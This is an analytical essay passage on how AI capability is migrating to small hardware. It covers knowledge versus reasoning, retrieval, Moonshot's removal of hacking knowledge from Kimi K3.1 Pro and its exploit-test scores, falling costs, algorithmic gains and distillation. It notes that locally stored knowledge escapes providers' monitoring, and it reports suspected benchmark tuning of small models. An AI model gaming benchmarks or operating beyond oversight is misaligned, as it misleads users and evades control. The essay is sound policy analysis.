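In *Decoupling Knowledge and Reasoning in LLMs*, Yang, Gao and Wu (2025) tried to measure knowledge and reasoning separately in 15 models. Each model answered multiple-choice questions twice, once immediately and once after writing out its reasoning. Yang and colleagues used the accuracy of the immediate answers to measure knowledge, and the improvement after reasoning to measure reasoning ability. The table gives percentages for some of the models on MMLU, the set of exam questions.

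| Model | Immediate answers | With reasoning | Wrong answers corrected | Right answers spoiled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 1B | 35.1 | 35.1 | 29.4 | 52.6 |
| LLaMA 8B | 60.3 | 65.7 | 40.0 | 17.3 |
| LLaMA 70B | 81.1 | 82.4 | 38.1 | 7.2 |
| Qwen 32B | 79.5 | 81.1 | 33.9 | 6.8 |
| QwQ 32B | 77.7 | 85.6 | 54.6 | 5.5 |

Between the 1-billion and 70-billion-parameter LLaMA models, the accuracy of immediate answers rose by 46 points. The gain from reasoning rose from almost nothing to about five points at 8 billion parameters, then fell to one. Most of that rise came from reasoning changing fewer right answers to wrong ones. Yang and colleagues conclude that extra parameters improve knowledge more than reasoning, and that reasoning improves little beyond about 8 billion parameters.

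The measure has two problems. A model that gets 81% of the questions right has few mistakes left to correct, and those are probably on the hardest ones. A large model may also do some reasoning internally before giving an immediate answer, and this method would count that reasoning as knowledge.

The last two rows of the table are more convincing. QwQ is the same size as Qwen 32B, but its developers trained it to reason, and it corrected 55% of its wrong immediate answers, compared with 34% for Qwen 32B. Training evidently had more effect on this skill than the increase from 8 billion to 70 billion parameters. The benefit of reasoning also depended heavily on the subject. Across the 15 models, reasoning added 19 points on average in mathematics but took away three in political science, where a model can't deduce a fact it lacks.

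### Where reasoning and stored facts mix

Reasoning can help a model recall facts it has stored but can't produce immediately. In *Thinking to Recall*, Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026) gave factual questions to three models that can answer with or without reasoning. Most of the questions asked for a single fact, with nothing to deduce. The team sampled up to 100 answers to each question and counted the questions with at least one right answer. Reasoning always raised this number, and in some cases nearly doubled it.

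Part of the benefit came from extra computation alone. When the team replaced the reasoning of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash with "Let me think", repeated to the same length, the model's accuracy still rose from 20.6% to 26.2% on one set of questions and from 45.7% to 55.4% on another.

Recalling related facts helped too. When asked for the tenth king of Nepal, the model was wrong if it answered immediately but right after listing the kings. Recalling false facts had the opposite effect. On the first set of questions, 41% of answers were right when all the facts in the reasoning were true, and 26% when at least one was false. Hard questions make both false facts and wrong answers more likely, but a smaller gap remained when the team compared answers to the same question.

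So removing facts from a model could also make it worse at recalling the facts that remain. But Gekhman and colleagues found that giving the model the related facts as text still helped when reasoning was turned off. A small model might therefore get much of this help from documents, although in the experiment the model still had to recall the final answer from its parameters.

In *Can small AI models think as well as large ones?*, Goedecke gives two further reasons why reasoning may be hard to separate from knowledge. People learn techniques from concrete examples and can apply them generally only after a lot of practice. If models need examples in the same way, removing the examples might remove the technique too. Good reasoning may also depend on broad concepts that take many parameters to represent. He cites research by Anthropic in which questions about dogs activated only a "dog" pattern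 in a small model, while a large one also had patterns for "animal" and "pet".

Goedecke doubts that the most useful models will ever be pure reasoners with almost no general knowledge. Neither argument sets a minimum size, though, and he also gives evidence that such a minimum can fall. GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters, scored about 44% on MMLU, while a later Gemma model 58 times smaller scored about 65%.

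### Removing one subject from Kimi K3.1 Pro

In October 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot AI removed specific knowledge from a model's training and measured what the model lost. The model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, has nearly 3 trillion parameters and is the earlier Kimi K3 with much more training, according to Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog*. Moonshot planned to let anyone download it and didn't want it to extend what AI can do in cyberattacks. *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model as fears grow* (Baptista, 2026) reports that the company therefore removed cybersecurity material from the training text and practice tasks but kept general coding.

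In the test, described by Maier (2026) in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, the model gets the source code of a program with a recently disclosed flaw, the finished program and a short hint. It has three attempts to exploit the flaw to run arbitrary code. A version trained with the security material solved 90.5% of the tasks, and the released version solved 81%. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Kimi K3 had solved 33.3%.

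The released model gained 48 points over Kimi K3, compared with 57 for the unfiltered version, so most of the improvement apparently came from getting better at programming and at long tasks in general. But removing the specific material doubled the failure rate, from 9.5% to 19%.

This result fits the cognitive core fairly well, because a general skill carried over to a field that the later training had largely left out. But the experiment removed less knowledge than it may seem to. The new model started from the parameters of Kimi K3, which had presumably already learned a lot about security. The test also supplied the code and a hint, so the model didn't need to remember much about the programs it was attacking. And because Moonshot removed practice tasks along with text, the model may have lost points because it lacked practice rather than facts.

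Kimi K3.1 Pro's size also limits what we can conclude about small computers. General programming ability may require a model that large. If so, a small model with a complete library of hacking manuals would still do worse at hacking than Kimi K3.1 Pro without one. Removing facts from a model that already has this general ability is a weak safeguard, because a user can supply them again as text.

### How a model looks something up

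The usual method of keeping knowledge outside the model is retrieval-augmented generation. *Memory in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, summarises it as index, retrieve and fuse.

1. A program divides a collection of documents into passages of, say, 200 words.
2. A small neural network turns each passage into a list of several hundred numbers, which the program stores in an index. Passages with similar meanings get similar lists.
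3. When a question arrives, the same network turns it into a list too.
4. The program finds the passages whose lists are most similar to the question's. A common measure of similarity between the question's list **q** and a passage's list **p** is (**q** · **p**) / (|**q**| |**p**|), which is 1 when the two point in the same direction and near 0 when they are unrelated.
5. The program puts the best few passages in front of the question, and the language model reads them and answers.

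A model that can't recall when the town of Eliot, Maine, was founded could find the date this way. More capable systems let the model write its own searches, read the results and search again.

A model can use text in its prompt much more easily than text from its training. Patel calculates that Llama 3 with 70 billion parameters keeps 320 kilobytes of working memory for each token it reads, while its parameters amount to 0.07 bits per token of training text. Karpathy compares the parameters to a hazy memory of something read a year ago, and notes that models answer questions about a book much better when the relevant chapter is in the prompt.

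### What a lookup costs

By Allen-Zhu and Li's count, the English Wikipedia and all English textbooks together contain 20.5 billion words. At six bytes per word, the text takes up 123 gigabytes. Dividing it into 200-word passages, with one list of numbers per passage, requires about 100 million lists. If each list has 768 one-byte numbers, they take up another 79 gigabytes. The total of about 200 gigabytes fits on an ordinary laptop's disk.

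Suppose a model with 3 billion parameters reads five of these passages (about 1,300 tokens) and then processes a question and answer totaling 50 tokens. The table compares this model with a trillion-parameter model that uses 32 billion parameters per token and answers from memory.

| | Large model, no lookup | Small model with lookup |
|---|---|---|
| Memory for parameters | 1,000 GB | 3 GB |
| Disk space for documents and index | None | 200 GB |
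| Tokens processed | 50 | 1,350 |
| Operations | 3.2 × 10^12 | 8.1 × 10^12 |

The small model does two and a half times as much arithmetic as the large one but needs less than 1% as much memory. A gaming card that performs 10^14 useful operations a second could do that arithmetic in about a tenth of a second. If both models generated several thousand tokens of reasoning before answering, the small model would also do less arithmetic than the large one.

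Searching also takes time. Comparing a question with every passage means reading 79 gigabytes, which takes 26 seconds from a disk that reads three gigabytes a second. Programs therefore group similar passages and check only the most promising groups. Checking 1% of the groups takes about a quarter of a second, but it can miss the right passage. A person asking one question would hardly notice that delay, but 10,000 lookups in a row would add about 45 minutes to a task.

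Knowing what to look up is harder. For example, ACE inhibitors, a common type of blood-pressure drug, can cause a dry cough. A doctor who knows this will ask a patient with a dry cough about medication, but a model that lacks the fact might search only for lung diseases and never learn that a drug could be the cause. Small models also have to recognise when they lack a fact, and Li's results on founding years suggest that models often guess instead.

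Lookup may be weakest for ideas that depend on an unexpected connection between facts. A million facts form about 500 billion pairs, far too many to search one by one. A model with all million facts in its parameters might connect a useful pair without a search. Nobody has measured how often this happens in large models, so it is unclear how much worse a small model that looks facts up would be at producing such ideas.

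Errors also build up when a task needs many lookups. If each search finds the right passage 95% of the time and the failures are independent, a model that needs 20 passages finds all of them only 36% of the time. Searching again helps when the model detects that a passage is missing.

### Small models with separate memories

Researchers have tried several ways to move facts out of a model's main parameters. DeepMind's RETRO, from 2021, retrieved passages from a database of two trillion tokens while generating text. It predicted text about as well as models with 25 times as many parameters. That saving is much larger than the one from looping, but predicting text is a weaker test than hard reasoning, and prediction is easier when the database contains similar passages. At four bytes per token, the database's text alone would take up eight terabytes.

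Yu and Zheng (2025), in *ExplicitLM*, gave a model a memory of about a million readable text entries that people can inspect and correct, and trained the model and its search method together. The model had found a relevant entry 49% more often when its prediction was correct than when it was wrong. This suggests that finding the right entry matters a lot, though easy questions may also be easier to look up.

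A separate memory can also consist of parameters. *Pretraining with hierarchical memories* (2025) describes a small "anchor" model for reasoning and common knowledge, with a large bank of extra parameters for rare facts. For each question, the system loads only the small part of the bank that matches the topic, so the anchor can stay in fast memory and the bank in slower, larger storage. An ordinary large model can't use slow storage this way because it needs so many of its parameters for every token. By Goedecke's figures, a phone that moves three gigabytes a second would take about a minute per token to run a model with 175 gigabytes of parameters, or about 30 seconds if rounding the parameters halved their size.

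Some external memories take up far more space than the text they cover. One older method, *k*NN-LM, stores a long list of numbers for every token in its library so that it can find passages similar to the one it is writing. *MLP Memory* (2025) puts its storage at 40 terabytes for five billion tokens, or 8,000 bytes per token, compared with about four bytes for plain text. *MLP Memory* instead trains a separate four-gigabyte network, with a billion parameters, to imitate this search. But that puts the facts back into parameters. At two bits per parameter, the network could hold 0.4 bits per token of the library, whereas the text contains about three bits per token. The network may retain the most useful information, but it can't replace a library of rare facts.

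### How cheap storage would help small hardware

If lookup works well, a general AI system with a small core could keep most facts on a disk, as a chess program can with its endgame tables. The trillion-parameter model in the table would need dozens of gaming cards, while the small model and its library would fit on one laptop.

Keeping facts in cheap storage outside the model would also make a system easier to update. Adding a fact to a library takes one new file and no training, whereas Allen-Zhu and Li's models needed up to 1,000 exposures to each fact during training to store it efficiently. A small group could therefore turn a core that somebody else had trained into a specialist by giving it the right documents.

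Keeping knowledge outside the model, on its owner's disk, would make dangerous uses harder to control. A company that runs a search engine can refuse or report suspicious requests, but nobody else sees what a model looks up on its owner's disk. Limits on large computers wouldn't affect such a system once its core was available to download. The stored knowledge would help an attacker more in software than in biology, which also takes laboratory skills that aren't written down.

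Goedecke points out that small models have already overtaken GPT-3.5, which people once thought would be transformative on a phone, but that most of these models remain toys because larger ones give much better results. This explains which models people choose, but a small model reaching GPT-3.5's level still counts as compute migration.

Whether keeping facts outside the model overcomes the storage limit therefore depends mainly on how small the reasoning core can be. Giving VibeThinker a library of facts would probably do little to close its gap to Gemini 3 Pro on the harder programming test, because the problems test skill with algorithms much more than memory.

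## How fast language models have become cheaper

Language models provide the most direct evidence that general AI systems can shrink. Since 2023 the price of reaching a given benchmark score has fallen roughly tenfold a year, and models that fit on a gaming card do as well on many tests as models that recently needed dozens of cards. The cause is less clear. If most of the gains come from better algorithms that work on any hardware, language models are following the same path as chess programs. But if the gains depend on somebody running very large computers, the two cases differ in a way that matters for controlling AI.

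### Models that fit on one gaming card

In August 2025, Epoch AI found that the best models anyone can download and run on a single gaming graphics card matched the best models of any kind from 6 to 12 months earlier. Epoch's example of such a card was Nvidia's RTX 5090, which has 32 gigabytes of memory and then cost under $2,500.

Epoch measured performance with two sets of exam questions, an index that combines several benchmarks, and LMArena, a website where people vote for the better of two unnamed models' answers. LMArena uses the votes to calculate Elo ratings. These pairs come from Epoch's data.

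| Small model | Parameters | Released | Earlier frontier model | Measure | Scores | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 | 27 billion | June 2024 | GPT-4 (June 2023) | User votes | 1286 and 1275 | 12 months |
| Phi-4 | 15 billion | December 2024 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) | GPQA-Diamond | 57.5 and 54 | 6 months |
| Gemma 3 | 27 billion | March 2025 | GPT-4o (May 2024) | User votes | 1363 and 1343 | 10 months |
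| Qwen3-30B | 31 billion | July 2025 | o1 (December 2024) | Combined index | 53 and 52 | 8 months |

Epoch lists GPT-4 at 1.8 trillion parameters, 67 times as many as Gemma 2. At one byte per parameter, GPT-4 would need the memory of 57 RTX 5090s, while Gemma 2, which users slightly preferred a year later, fits on one.

The largest models in Epoch's comparison have about 33 billion parameters, slightly too many to fit on the card at one byte each. To run them on it, a user has to round the parameters more coarsely, but developers usually publish scores for the unrounded model. Allen-Zhu and Li's experiments with invented biographies suggest that coarse rounding can make a model lose some of its stored facts, so the delay may be a little longer in practice.

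Epoch's figure is also 16 months old. VibeThinker, a more recent model with 3 billion parameters, nearly equalled Gemini 3 Pro on some maths tests about seven months later. This suggests that the delay is still short for skills that a program can score.

### What a given score costs

Prices provide newer and broader evidence. In *The plunging price of thought*, Roodman (2026) examined how cheaply one could reach a given score at different dates on five benchmarks of maths, science and games of skill. Summarising that work in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, Roodman and Bye (2026) report that the cost fell by about 47% a quarter, or 13-fold a year. In January 2025, an OpenAI reasoning model scored 75% on GPQA-Diamond for about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna matched that score for 0.04 cents a question.

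The cost of a given level of performance falls more slowly as that level gets older. At first it falls at a rate of 75-fold a year, but two years later the rate is only 4.7-fold. If the quarterly rate changed smoothly in between, a given score would become about 350 times cheaper in the first two years and at most another 22 times cheaper in the next two. Roodman and Bye suggest that companies can charge a premium for a new ability until competitors catch up. If so, some of the early fall comes from shrinking profit margins rather than from a drop in the computation needed.

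Earlier estimates vary widely. Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* includes a study in which the price of a fixed score fell between 9-fold and 900-fold a year, depending on the task and the score. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate of 24.5-fold a year for one set of maths problems, MATH 500, and 3.2-fold for another, AIME 2024. Some of this variation probably reflects how recently each level of performance was first reached, since prices fall fastest at first.

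The 2026 study found that the price of using language models fell more slowly for games (7- to 10-fold a year) than for maths (16- to 19-fold). The games figures don't cover chess engines, which already cost almost nothing to run. But they do show that a task doesn't get cheaper quickly for a language model just because it is a game.

The price of an answer is a poor guide to the size of the computer that produced it. At $2 an hour for an H100, four hundredths of a cent pays for about 0.7 seconds of one chip. A provider can sell answers at that price from a model that fills a dozen chips because hundreds of customers share them. The mixture-of-experts design lowers the price further, but the provider still has to keep all the parameters in memory. Someone at home with one card can't split the cost of that memory with other users. Prices have therefore probably fallen faster than the amount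 of hardware an individual would need.

Benchmark prices also leave out some costs. One commenter on Roodman and Bye's article pointed out that real work involves repeated attempts, checking and human approval, and expected its total cost to fall much more slowly than benchmark prices. Another asked how much of the price decline came from investors covering AI companies' losses.

### Chips, competition and algorithms

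*The Price of Progress* finds that the price of a given level of performance fell 5- to 10-fold a year on benchmarks of knowledge, reasoning, maths and software. It tries to separate three possible causes: cheaper chips, sellers accepting smaller profits, and better algorithms that get the same performance from less computation.

The team looked only at open models to remove most of the effect of competition. Any company can host an open model, so a seller who charges far more than the computing costs will lose customers to another host. After dividing out the falling price of hardware, the team found an improvement of about threefold a year, which they attribute to algorithms.

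Threefold a year is much slower than 13-fold, but much faster than the progress in chess. Better algorithms cut the compute needed to match the best PC chess programs of 1995 by a factor of about 50 over a quarter of a century, or roughly 1.16 a year. Even the 32-fold gain between the 2013 and 2021 versions of Stockfish was only about 1.5 a year. General systems may lack many of the conveniences of games, but so far this hasn't made their algorithms improve more slowly. One likely reason is that far more people and money now go into language models than ever went into chess programs.

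Meanwhile, the best performance has not become cheap. *The Price of Progress* notes that much recent progress on benchmarks required more expensive models. A talk by an Epoch researcher, *Rising Cost of Evaluations, Falling Cost of Intelligence*, connects this to reasoning models, whose performance keeps improving as users spend more on each answer. A new record score can therefore be very expensive to reach, even when matching last year's record costs very little.

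### Training gains that grow with scale

The usual measure of progress in training a model, as opposed to running one, is the compute-equivalent gain, the factor by which a better algorithm cuts the training compute needed for the same performance. In 2024 Ho and colleagues estimated from hundreds of published language models that all the algorithmic improvements between 2012 and 2023 together gave a gain of about 22,000. If this gain applied at every scale, a newcomer in 2023 could have used one chip to train a model that would have needed 22,000 such chips with the methods of 2012.

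Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tried to find the individual improvements behind this figure. They trained small transformers and changed one component at a time, such as how the numbers passing between layers are normalised or the procedure that adjusts the parameters. Most changes gave less than a twofold gain. Together, the changes gave a 7.9-fold gain, including the switch from the older LSTM design to the transformer. Multiplying the separate gains gives 21.7, so the improvements partly duplicate each other.

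Some improvements were hard to test this way, so the team took estimates from other research: a factor of about 2 for mixture of experts, 3 for better data and 1.6 for better ways of dividing text into tokens. Including these brings the total to about 76-fold, which leaves 99.7% of the supposed 22,000-fold gain unaccounted for.

The team's explanation is that some gains grow with the amount of compute. They tested this by training LSTMs and transformers of several sizes. An LSTM reads text one token at a time and keeps only a fixed-size summary of what it has read, whereas a transformer can look back at every earlier token. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the transformer to reach a fairly poor level of prediction, and 29 times as much to reach a better one.

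A little algebra shows how this can happen. Suppose the avoidable part of a model's prediction error is *a* × *C*^(−*α*) with the old method and *b* × *C*^(−*β*) with the new one. Setting the two errors equal gives a gain proportional to

*C*^(1 − *α*/*β*)

If *α* and *β* are equal, the exponent is zero and the gain is the same at every scale. If the new method's error falls faster, the gain grows with scale. With *α*/*β* = 0.75, for example, 10,000 times as much compute makes the gain ten times as large.

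The other gain of this kind came from dividing compute better between model size and data. In 2020 Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI advised developers to use most of any extra compute for larger models. In 2022 DeepMind's Chinchilla study found that parameters and training text should grow in equal proportion, which works out at about 20 tokens per parameter. The two recipes nearly agree for small models but diverge as models grow. GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens. Under the newer rule, the same compute would have been better used to train a model of about 50 billion parameters on a trillion tokens. This improvement also makes the finished model smaller, in this case by a factor of more than three.

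Gundlach and colleagues extended their curves to 1.3 × 10^22 operations, their figure for a typical notable model of 2023. At that scale, switching from LSTMs to transformers gives a 352-fold gain, dividing compute better gives 3.7-fold, and everything else gives 2.6-fold. Together these give a gain of about 3,360-fold, which leaves a factor of 6.5 unexplained. Because gains multiply, the team compares them by their logarithms. By that measure, the first two gains, which grow with compute, make up 88% of the explained gain.

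They conclude that new algorithms have benefited large developers far more than small ones. For a run of 10^16 operations, they estimate that the algorithms of this period gave only about a 20-fold gain. They estimate that chips improved 32-fold over ten years, so hardware mattered more at that scale.

A better method for training language models may do little for anyone who can't afford a large training run, whereas a better chess program helps even on an old computer, as the experiments with Stockfish at the speed of 1990s processors showed. Chess gains also depend on scale when the hardware is very weak, since decades of progress in chess software made little difference on a graphing calculator. The chess results also concern running a finished program, while the language-model results concern creating one. Someone who downloads a trained model benefits from the large training run without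 paying for it.

### How far that result reaches

The largest model in these experiments had 29 million parameters. Training it on 20 tokens per parameter would take about 10^17 operations, so the figures for 2023 extrapolate the curves by a factor of more than 100,000 in compute. A small error in either slope would therefore cause a large error in those figures. The two gains still accounted for most of the total when the team changed the difference between the slopes by 25% in either direction. But researchers have spent years learning how to train large transformers and hardly any time on large LSTMs. With similar effort, LSTMs might do better, in which case the transformer's advantage would grow less with scale.

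The 22,000-fold estimate may also be too high. Gundlach and colleagues mention Whitfill's argument that it is about ten times too large, because the newest algorithms tended to appear in the models with the most compute. Correcting for this would bring the estimate close to the 3,360-fold gain they can account for.

"Small scale" here means runs of about 10^15 operations, the size to which the 76-fold total applies. A gaming card performing 10^14 useful operations a second could finish such a run in ten seconds, and in a month it could do about 2.6 × 10^20 operations. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that transformers were already about 77 times as efficient as LSTMs at the compute levels of 2017, before counting any other improvement. A hobbyist who can run one card for a month has therefore received a good part of the gain, though less than the largest companies.

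Better data may help small models most. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) collected published training recipes and public datasets from 2019 to 2025. They trained models on different combinations and tested them on ten fairly easy benchmarks. The largest runs used 10^19 operations, which takes a gaming card a little over a day. Newer data gave a 12-fold gain and newer recipes a 3.7-fold gain. The two gains were mostly independent, so they multiply to about 44-fold over six years, or 1.9-fold a year.

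Replacing Gundlach and colleagues' estimate of 3 for data with 12 would raise their small-scale total from 76 to about 300. This is only a rough correction, because the studies used different years, scales and measures, and 300 is still far below 22,000. Patel and Han also explain why the gain from data might shrink with scale: a large model, unlike a small one, has enough capacity to absorb a huge amount of mediocre text and still pick out what is useful. In their view, the main achievement of model research was to make very large training runs possible, which doesn't help someone with a small computer.

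Progress at small scale can also be quick when people aim for it. *Evidence on AI R&D progress from NanoGPT* describes a public contest to train a 124-million-parameter model to a fixed level of prediction error on eight H100 chips. Between May 2024 and March 2026, the training time fell from 45 minutes to 1.43 minutes, a 31-fold improvement. Some of this came from using the chips better rather than from needing fewer operations, and the contestants tuned their methods to this one target. Even so, the slow progress that Gundlach and colleagues found at small scale may partly reflect a lack of interest, just as few programmers tune chess engines for very slow machines. Progress was also quick in image recognition. Gundlach and colleagues cite a 2020 study by Hernandez and Brown in which the compute needed to equal AlexNet, a famous network from 2012, fell 44-fold in seven years.

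Any single rate of progress is also hard to interpret when gains depend on scale. Suppose a company adds mixture of experts to ever larger transformers, and this always halves the compute they need. The gain over ordinary transformers stays at twofold, so the rate of progress is zero, but the gain over LSTMs grows by about 63% a year because the models get larger. A newcomer whose budget stays the same sees none of that growth.

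Davidson (2026) argues in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* that this distortion is small if companies compare each model with the previous one. In an invented example, a company's 2026 methods look 3.3 times as efficient as its 2025 methods at the new model's scale, and 2.5 times as efficient at the old model's. Most of the gain remains at the smaller scale because compute only tripled between the two models. This is a good reason to trust reports of fast yearly progress at the frontier, but it doesn't show how much the same methods would help a training run 10,000 times smaller, which is the comparison that matters for a PC.

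### The large computers behind small models

A model that needs little hardware to run may have needed a great deal to train. Developers often train small models on far more text than recommended under the Chinchilla rule, because when millions of people use a model, the savings from running a smaller one outweigh the cost of the extra training. Meta trained the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 on about 15 trillion tokens, 94 times the recommended amount. This took about 7.2 × 10^23 operations, more than twice as many as GPT-3, although GPT-3 is 22 times as large. Running costs have therefore fallen partly because developers do more computation in training so that each use takes less.

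Distillation hides more computation. In the simplest form, the stronger model (the teacher) writes answers, and the smaller one (the student) learns to predict them. If the developer can see the teacher's probabilities, the student can learn from those too, by minimising

−Σ *p*(*t*) log *q*(*t*)

for each position in the text. Here *p*(*t*) is the teacher's probability that the next token is *t*, and *q*(*t*) is the student's. An ordinary text shows that "take the tablets with" came before "food" on one occasion. A teacher might give "food" 60%, "water" 30% and "milk" 5%, so a single example tells the student about several possible continuations.

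Epoch's list of small models includes s1-32B, which shows how misleading it can be to count only a model's final round of training. In January 2025 researchers from Stanford and other institutions trained Alibaba's Qwen2.5-32B on 1,000 questions with reasoning written by Google's Gemini. This took 26 minutes on 16 H100 chips, or about seven chip-hours, and raised the model's score on GPQA-Diamond from 47% to 59.6%. But Alibaba had already trained Qwen2.5-32B on up to 18 trillion tokens, which would take about 2.5 million chip-hours at 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second. That figure excludes the computing Google used for Gemini.

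Chess has a milder version of this, since Stockfish's neural network learned from positions that an older program had searched. But anyone could repeat that work on ordinary computers, and training KataGo from scratch now costs a few thousand dollars. Nobody has trained a language model comparable to those on Epoch's list for that little without relying on larger models or somebody else's finished model.

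This affects what a limit on large training runs could achieve. Small developers could go on distilling models that people have already downloaded, but the limit would stop the supply of better models to distill. Small models' progress would then slow after some time if it comes mainly from learning from large ones, but would continue if better data and methods are enough by themselves.

### Scores that flatter small models

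Epoch warns that developers are more likely to tune small open models to particular benchmarks, so the delay in real use may be longer than 6 to 12 months. Its data suggest that the delay depends on the test. Qwen3-32B, released in April 2025, scored 66.8 on GPQA-Diamond. The frontier models on Epoch's list had passed that level by December 2024, less than five months earlier. But Qwen3-32B's rating from user votes was 1346, about the same as that of GPT-4o, which was released almost a year before it.

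Alibaba's Qwen3-32B scored practically the same as OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on GPQA-Diamond, but its user rating was 60 points lower. By the Elo formula, users would prefer GPT-4.1's answer about 59% of the time. This doesn't prove that Alibaba tuned its model to the exam, because Qwen3-32B reasons at length before answering, which helps more with hard science questions than with everyday requests, and people may vote for a pleasant style. But a buyer who looked only at the science score would have expected the models to be equally good.

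Language models have no test as conclusive as winning a game of chess, so claims about how far they have shrunk are only as reliable as the benchmark used. Exam questions are also a poor measure of obscure knowledge, where Li found almost no improvement at a fixed model size, and of performance on long tasks in which a model has to recover from its own mistakes.

### A frontier that keeps moving

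People usually compare chess programs on phones with the human champion, whose level hardly changes, but they usually compare small language models with frontier models, which keep improving.

That frontier has been accelerating. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* found strong evidence of faster progress on three of four measures, apparently because of reasoning models, which improved two to three times as fast as other models. If small models stay nine months behind a frontier that moves twice as fast, the gap in ability doubles. Small models can therefore fall further behind the best ones even as any fixed ability needs less and less hardware, and which trend matters depends on the use.

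Tabarrok (2026) argues in *The Price of Intelligence is Falling Rapidly* that open models are less of a threat than they seem, because frontier models are also becoming cheaper to run at any given level of performance. This is convincing as a point about competition between companies, because a customer has no reason to settle for last year's model if this year's costs the same.

It does less to answer Byrnes's point that some dangers, such as a manufactured pandemic, depend on absolute ability. A better model in a data centre would have to help against those dangers in a specific way, such as by speeding up vaccines or spotting suspicious orders of DNA, and somebody would have to put those defences in place before the weaker model spread. A delay of six to twelve months may be enough time to repair a widely used program, but it is very short for building vaccine factories.

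Epoch AI notes that models for personal computers are accessible to billions of people, and that the short delay has direct implications for policy. Its measurements cover exam questions and general conversation, so they don't establish that a dangerous ability would follow the same schedule. An ability that needs many rare facts or long, reliable work could take longer to reach a gaming card, while a narrow one that can be scored automatically could take less time.

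### Faster pretraining in 2026

New data have since shown a sudden improvement in pretraining, the first stage of a language model's training, in which it learns to predict text. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, published in November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist reported the prediction errors of the company's models since GPT-3.5 (Pachocki, 2026). The paper describes modern AI as mostly using one simple process, training a predictor on a very large body of text, and proposes the predictor's error as a shared measure of progress. This measure, log-perplexity, is lower for better predictors. It is the average of −log *p* over a text the model has not seen, where *p* is the probability the model gave to each token that came next.

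According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99, GPT-4 about 0.91, and a model that began producing groundbreaking results in mathematics about 0.76. If these scores are natural logarithms, the typical probability the models gave the right token rose from 37% to 40% and then to 47%.

Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted two straight lines to the data for the evaluation organisation METR. The error fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast. Under ordinary scaling laws, the decline would slow, because each further reduction takes more compute than the last.

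The drop may have less dramatic explanations. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up its pretraining for two years, and that when it solved the problem, two years of accumulated research and a large stock of unused computing power took effect at once. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, also notes that the error changed little in the almost three years from GPT-4 to GPT-5.2, and reports the philosopher Toby Ord's worry that the shape of the graph is an artefact of measurement. OpenAI tested the models on a small sample of its own code, and it changed how it divided text into tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. Mowshowitz doubts that this explains the result. The tokens changed well before 2026, so that change can't easily account for the later drop.

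The measure also misses everything that happens after pretraining. Kaplan's *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), which publishes Anthropic's own curve, points out that the measure doesn't depend on reinforcement learning. Lorica's *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (2026) gives the example of GPT-4o and o3, which had about the same pretraining error but scored 127 and 149 on a capability index. The sudden improvement doesn't appear in broad capability indexes either. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports METR's tentative explanation for the gap between OpenAI's perplexity and the capability measures, that models differ in how much they gain from writing longer answers.

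Whether small hardware can benefit from the improvement depends more on what caused it than on how large it was. If OpenAI mainly trained larger models with more compute, its results are not evidence of how well a small model can do. If it found better data or a better learning method, small models might improve as well, unless the method works only at large scale. OpenAI has not published the size of most of these models, so outsiders can't tell which caused the improvement.

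Small models could still benefit indirectly. A better large model is a better teacher for small ones, and it can also help researchers look for more efficient methods. Pachocki thinks AI could bring a wave of fundamental advances in pretraining as soon as 2027. Experiments that need little compute are the easiest for AI systems to run in large numbers. AI agents had set four of the official records in the NanoGPT contest by April 2026.

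The new data may also change how we interpret Epoch's delay of 6 to 12 months. Epoch measured it in August 2025, near the end of a long period when OpenAI's pretraining barely advanced. Most of the progress in those years came from training models to reason, and a small model can learn much of this skill from a large one's written reasoning, as s1-32B did. Improvements from a larger pretrained model may be harder to copy. If so, the delay will have grown since early 2026, at least for abilities that depend on model size. To test this, researchers would need the same kind of curve for models of a fixed size, trained from scratch with a fixed amount of compute.
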